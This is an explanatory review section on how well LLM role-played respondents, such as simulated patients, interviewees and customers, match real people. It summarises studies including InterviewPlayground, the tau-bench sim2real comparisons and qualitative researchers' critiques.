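Abdulhai and colleagues first used prompts to remind their models of the role at every step and have them rewrite replies that departed from it, but inconsistencies remained. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using each reply's consistency with the prompt as the reward. Compared with the original model, consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. Reinforcement learning worked better than training on example conversations alone, and consistency stayed high in longer dialogues.

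If these are relative gains over the model's scores in the earlier comparison, the trained versions reached about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Such high scores should be read with some caution, because the reward and the main result use the same measure. Human raters also didn't agree well on consistency. Pairs of them gave the same verdict about 73% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, averaged 0.30.

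The reward compares each reply with the prompt, not with earlier replies. If Marta mentioned the ice and later denied it, both replies could get full marks because neither conflicts with her background. Abdulhai and colleagues leave training on all their measures at once to future work. They also warn that their reward may penalise reasonable changes, such as a patient feeling a little better after a good session.

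## How closely role-played respondents match real people

A role-played respondent can be brief, truthful and consistent and still behave unlike the people it stands in for. Researchers have tested whether transcripts look human, whether a simulated study ranks interviewers or chatbots in the same order as a study with people, and whether the two studies produce the same numbers.

A role-played respondent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose three trainees uncover 40%, 50% and 60% of a real patient's history, but 70%, 80% and 90% of the history of Marta, the bus driver with the sore knee. Marta's scores put the trainees in the right order, but a school that relied on them would think all three were ready for the ward. Her transcripts might also look human, because a reader can't tell from a good answer that a real patient would have held it back.

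### Does the transcript look human?

How closely role-played respondents match real people depends on how researchers test it. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 16 annotators read 87 customer-service conversations and marked each customer as a person, a bot or "not sure". They judged real people to be human 80.0% of the time, a standard simulator 46.5%, and a simulator with better persona instructions 80.4%.

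An automated search produced those instructions. A program wrote personas, ran conversations with them and compared these with real conversations on 19 features, such as the share of very short messages. A language model then revised the program, and the cycle repeated. The search started with general traits, such as terseness and scepticism, and ended with concrete directions, such as keeping the order number out of the opening message and giving only one requested detail at a time.

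In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 messages from each of five people who chatted with fictional characters. A judge then saw a real message and a simulated one for the same point in a conversation and had to pick the real one, so a perfect simulator would fool the judge half the time. A prompted model fooled the judge 18% of the time, or 24% when given a profile of the person. A model trained on that person's chats did so 56% of the time.

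A side-by-side comparison is stricter because the judge can see what a person wrote in the same situation. UserLM-2.0's naturalness scores also depended heavily on which detector was used. A claim that role-played respondents look human therefore means little without a description of the test.

### How InterviewPlayground builds a respondent

*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI interviewers rank in the same order in simulated interviews as in real ones. Each simulated respondent has a persona of about one sentence, for example that James is a 42-year-old Asian American, and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits. The traits come from a review of writing on qualitative interviews.

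| Trait | What a low level means in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Relies on hearsay and gives thin answers |
| Understanding | Answers the literal question and misses its point |
| Reflexivity | Says what happened next when asked how it felt |
| Memory | Contradicts itself without noticing and accepts details the interviewer suggests |
| Verbosity | Answers in one sentence or less |
| Disclosure | Deflects personal questions |

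The review also identified hostile participants and participants with mental or physical impairments. Ivey and colleagues left out both groups because they considered these cases complex, high-stakes and relatively rare.

A language model then writes 200 first-person memories for each respondent. It writes 194 of them without being told the interview topic. The other six each express an insight from a published interview study on that topic, so the designers know what there is to find. When the interviewer asks a question, a program scores every memory:

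score(*m*) = cos(*q*, *m*) + *ε*, with *ε* drawn from N(0, *σ*²).

Here *q* and *m* are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the question and the memory, and *ε* is random noise that depends on the respondent's memory level. The five memories with the highest scores go into the prompt. Noise can push a relevant memory out of the top five, so a forgetful respondent may actually lack the answer to a good question rather than pretend to forget it.

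The prompt tells the model to treat the memories as impressions and not to quote them. The respondent should mention the one or two things that come to mind, hesitate, and sometimes get caught up in a minor detail. It may be unsure of its own motives, and it must not end a painful answer on a hopeful note. The prompt has no general ban on inventing facts, so the respondent can improvise when its five memories don't answer the question.

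### Fifteen studies with 450 people

Ivey and colleagues used the five AI interviewers from the SparkMe paper, all running on GPT-5.4 mini. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI in office work. The 15 studies included 450 people, who could speak their answers for up to 30 minutes. SparkMe's study with real workers had compared only two interviewers.

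The same interviewers then questioned 30 simulated respondents per topic, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each study has one average for real people and one for simulated respondents on each of 12 measures. The table shows the correlation between these two averages across the 15 studies, along with results when two much smaller models played the respondents.

| Measure | Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% interval) | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 0.8B |
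|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of relevant answers | 0.74 (0.37 to 0.91) | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Coverage of the interview guide | 0.95 (0.85 to 0.98) | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Relevant answers outside the guide | 0.90 (0.71 to 0.97) | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Coherence of the questions | 0.95 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Adapting to answers | 0.92 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 (0.93 to 0.99) | 0.95 | 0.93 |
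| Unclear questions | 0.85 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and rapport | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Overall experience | 0.67 (0.25 to 0.88) | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Comfort | 0.60 (0.13 to 0.85) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Number of turns | 0.94 (0.84 to 0.98) | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Length of answers | 0.85 (0.61 to 0.95) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

Repetitive questioning, especially by Interview-GPT, was also the most common failure in interviews with both real people and role-played respondents, and both groups complained about it in similar words. LLM-Roleplay covered the most of the interview guide with both groups, though it had come fourth of five on coverage in SparkMe's own simulations with Qwen3-30B. The respondents were only one of several changes from those simulations. The interviewers also had a new model and new topics, and the coverage score counted subtopics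 instead of facts.

Three experts in qualitative research also rated the realism of 100 six-turn excerpts, half from real people and half from role-played respondents. On a four-point scale, the role-played respondents averaged 3.51 and the real people 3.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experts then rated each participant's traits, and Ivey and colleagues compared the ratings with the assigned levels. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.89 for verbosity, 0.50 to 0.52 for knowledge, understanding, disclosure and reflexivity, and 0.27 for memory. Ivey and colleagues conclude that experts can identify five of the six traits, but only verbosity exceeds the usual minimum of about 0.67. Six turns may be too few to judge the traits reliably, since the experts did not agree well with one another either. They also couldn't see the memory bank, so they couldn't tell when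 a respondent had failed to recall something.

### What the correlations rest on

Five of the 12 measures describe the interviewer's behaviour, and the interviewer is the same program in both kinds of study. If it tends to ask leading questions, it will probably do so whoever answers. These measures depend little on the respondent. When the tiny model Qwen 3.5 0.8B played the respondents, the correlation for leading questions was still 0.93, while the correlation for the volume of relevant answers fell to 0.09. Without the five interviewer measures, Gemini's average drops from 0.86 to 0.81, which is still high.

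The number of independent observations is a bigger problem. The published intervals match the standard formula

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

with *n* = 15, which treats the 15 studies as unrelated. But each interviewer appears three times and may behave much the same each time. In the worst case, *n* would be 5, and the interval for coverage would run from 0.42 to almost 1. The interval for comfort would run from −0.60 to 0.97, which says almost nothing.

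The results for different respondent models also suggest a lot of noise. The correlation for comfort was 0.96 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.37 with the larger Qwen 3.5 9B, but the smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at simulating human comfort. The six largest models averaged between 0.77 and 0.86 across all measures, though, so developers can probably run early tests on a cheap one.

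Ivey and colleagues also fitted parts of the simulation to the human data. After the human studies, they set the mix of traits for each topic to match the 150 people interviewed about it, using those people's self-reports and the actual length of their answers. They call this their only later adjustment, but they also used the interviewees' 16,676 answers to estimate speaking speeds and pauses, which the program uses to decide when 30 simulated minutes are up.

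All five interviewers met the same 30 respondents on a given topic, so the mix of traits could help the simulation match the human data across topics but not identify which interviewers were better. A stronger test would use a fourth topic and fix the traits and timing before interviewing anyone.

Comfort and overall experience were the hardest to predict, partly because real people and simulated respondents expressed discomfort differently. Real people who disliked a question often said nothing to the interviewer and reported it afterwards, while simulated respondents tended to say they didn't want to get into it, and the interviewer then moved on. A pushy interviewer therefore gets a warning in the simulation that real people often wouldn't give.

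The prompt probably contributes to this, because it tells respondents with low disclosure to answer emotional questions with a deflecting phrase and nothing else. The measurements also differed, since people rated their own comfort while an LLM judge estimated the role-played respondents' comfort from the transcript. Running the same judge on the human transcripts would show how much of the mismatch comes from the judge.

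The paper reports that the simulation gave lower scores than people did for both comfort and overall experience. It includes little else about whether simulated and human scores were equal, as opposed to correlated.

### Simulated customers and chatbot users

Studies of simulated customers reach gloomier conclusions. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, and 31 simulators then played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the service agent throughout. The study combines six scores, each from 0 to 100, into an index of resemblance. Four cover behaviour, one covers how often the agent succeeded, and one covers how users rated it. For each feature of behaviour, the score is

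100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. According to the published components, about 42% of the 16.7-point difference comes from communication style, 23% from the ratings of the agent and only 4% from the agent's success rate. The success rate contributes little because, within groups of similarly difficult tasks, the rate with DeepSeek differed from the human rate by an average of 12 percentage points, but different groups of people also differed by 8.

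Simulators were particularly poor at rating the agent. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed to people by 55% of the scale and the agent's overall performance by 18%. Asking a role-played respondent is therefore not a reliable way to learn whether users liked a product.

The study also tested a prompt, based on these findings, to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person. The prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, against 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, but it shows that an instruction to behave more like a person can overshoot.

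In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked which people the simulated customers resemble. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks it completed in all five.

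With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the simulated success rate was off by an average of 15.1 points per difficulty level. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If the agent's true chance of success on a task is 20%, it will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the task will be placed in the "never" group. Later attempts with anyone, human or simulated, would look better than expected.

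Sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people, however, because everyone drew on the same tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was off by 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among participants over 55, the two groups' success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A single simulated customer cannot match both groups, and an average across them hides the agent's lower success rate with the Black speakers.

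Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% with real ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the failures in the simulations and 62.2% with real people. A developer who looked only at simulations would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it cope with confused customers.

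*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares the content of conversations, not their outcomes. It takes 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 domains, from song writing to nutrition, and has seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The prompted models also praised the chatbot far more often and revealed more about their supposed lives. The real users had talked to different chatbots from the simulators, and some of those may have deserved less praise, which could explain part of the difference in praise.

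A persona written for the task made some of this worse. GPT-5.2 averaged 659 words when playing "a human user" and 2,102 when playing someone suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. In all three models tested with both kinds of persona, the task-specific one also made personal disclosures less like those of real users. This is consistent with the tendency, already seen with longer backgrounds, to treat a profile as a list of things to mention.

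### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because the studies asked different questions.

| Study | Who the real people were | Systems they talked to | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivey and colleagues | Interviewees talking about their own lives | Five interviewers | Whether scores rise and fall together |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* | Crowd workers acting as customers | One agent | Behaviour, success rates and ratings |
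| Seshadri and colleagues | Participants acting as customers | One agent | Success rates |
| *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* | Chatbot users with their own tasks | Chatbots in existing logs | Behaviour |

How closely role-played respondents match real people probably depends most on what is measured. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, simulated customers raised the agent's success rate by up to 14 points, but if they raised every agent's rate equally, the agents would still be ranked correctly. Both customer-service studies tested only one agent with real people, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly.

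Patient simulated customers may not help every agent equally. They help most when an agent handles impatience badly, so a weak agent could outscore a better one in simulation. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* cites evaluations in which changing the simulator changed the ranking of the models being tested. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

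*SimulatorArena* (2025) offers some evidence from 909 conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on mathematics or a document. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and message style, their ratings of chatbots had a Spearman (rank) correlation of about 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks. This is lower than most of the correlations for AI interviewers, but still useful.

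The tasks also differ in how much small errors affect the score. An interviewer's score is averaged over 30 long conversations, so one odd answer hardly matters. In τ-bench, one wrong item in the final database turns a success into a failure. This automatic check also matches people's judgments poorly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures.

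The human benchmark in the customer-service studies is also somewhat artificial, because the participants followed a written scenario, as standardized patients do. A real customer returning an air purifier knows which one they bought, but a crowd worker can misread the instructions. Some of the customer errors that Seshadri and colleagues counted may therefore be mistakes in playing the role. The interviewees in the InterviewPlayground studies talked about themselves and had no script to follow.

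Better prompts explain some of the difference, particularly when designers fit them to human data. The automated search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* tried to match the conversations collected for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. On retail tasks, it raised the average behaviour score from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. The handwritten prompt for GPT-5-mini, by contrast, had made the index worse. Ivey and colleagues similarly matched their respondents' traits to those of real interviewees. Designers with no human conversations to work from can't count on the same results.

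*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also tested whether more lifelike simulated customers are useful for training agents. In 239 live chats with 36 people, an agent trained partly on conversations with these customers completed 36.4% of its tasks, while one trained only on the standard simulator completed 29.5%. If the chats were split about evenly between the agents, a raw difference of that size could be due to chance, but in an analysis that accounted for the tasks, the first agent's estimated odds of success were about double the other's.

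### Interviewing nobody

Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, raise an objection that would remain even if scores improved. They asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own projects with GPT-4-turbo as the participant, then compare its answers with a real person's transcript. The researchers were surprised at first by how many familiar themes came up, but became less impressed over several turns.

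One complaint was that the answers were too long. They averaged 357 words, partly because the prompt had asked for detail. A researcher called Mario in the paper also found them shallow, saying, "You can have detail without depth." Another researcher had interviewed occupational therapists who described best practice on the first day and admitted on the fourth that they often departed from it, whereas the model described only best practice.

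The model also blended the views of people who disagree. Asked to play a worker managed by software, it listed benefits that managers believe in but workers seldom see. It rarely challenged a question, whereas some real drivers told a researcher that she was wrong to assume their app gave them too little information. When another researcher described a low-income Latina student, the answers focused on what her community lacked, while an applicant with no stated background was given a supportive family with plenty of resources.

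Later prompts address some of these faults. The InterviewPlayground prompt tells respondents to hold lopsided opinions and, if they know the topic well, to correct a question's false premise. The experts' realism ratings for those respondents are encouraging, but each excerpt they rated had only six turns, and the researchers in Kapania and colleagues' study had also found the model plausible at first.

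Other objections concern the practice itself. A researcher who writes the participant's description chooses who is interviewed, and can rerun the interview until the answers suit the study. A model has no experiences to report and no stake in how the study represents it, and it can't decide that a subject is private. Kapania and colleagues argue that simulated participants displace the communities they are meant to represent. The researchers also feared that simulated interviews would damage those communities' trust and make qualitative work look easy to automate.

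These objections apply mainly when researchers use role-played respondents to predict what people would say. In that research, the driver's rejection of the question is the finding, and a simulation may miss it even if it reproduces most of a person's survey answers. A designer who uses respondents to test an interviewer doesn't claim to learn about people from the answers. Ivey and colleagues took their insights from published interviews with real participants and measured how well the interviewers drew out relevant material.

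Most of the 19 researchers thought role-played respondents could at best help them try out interview questions, and some saw a use in teaching, but they disagreed about both uses. Some doubted the use in teaching because the model talked freely even when the interviewer made no effort to build rapport, so students who practised on it might never learn to earn a person's trust. An AI interviewer trained or selected on such respondents could also neglect rapport and still score well when tested on them.
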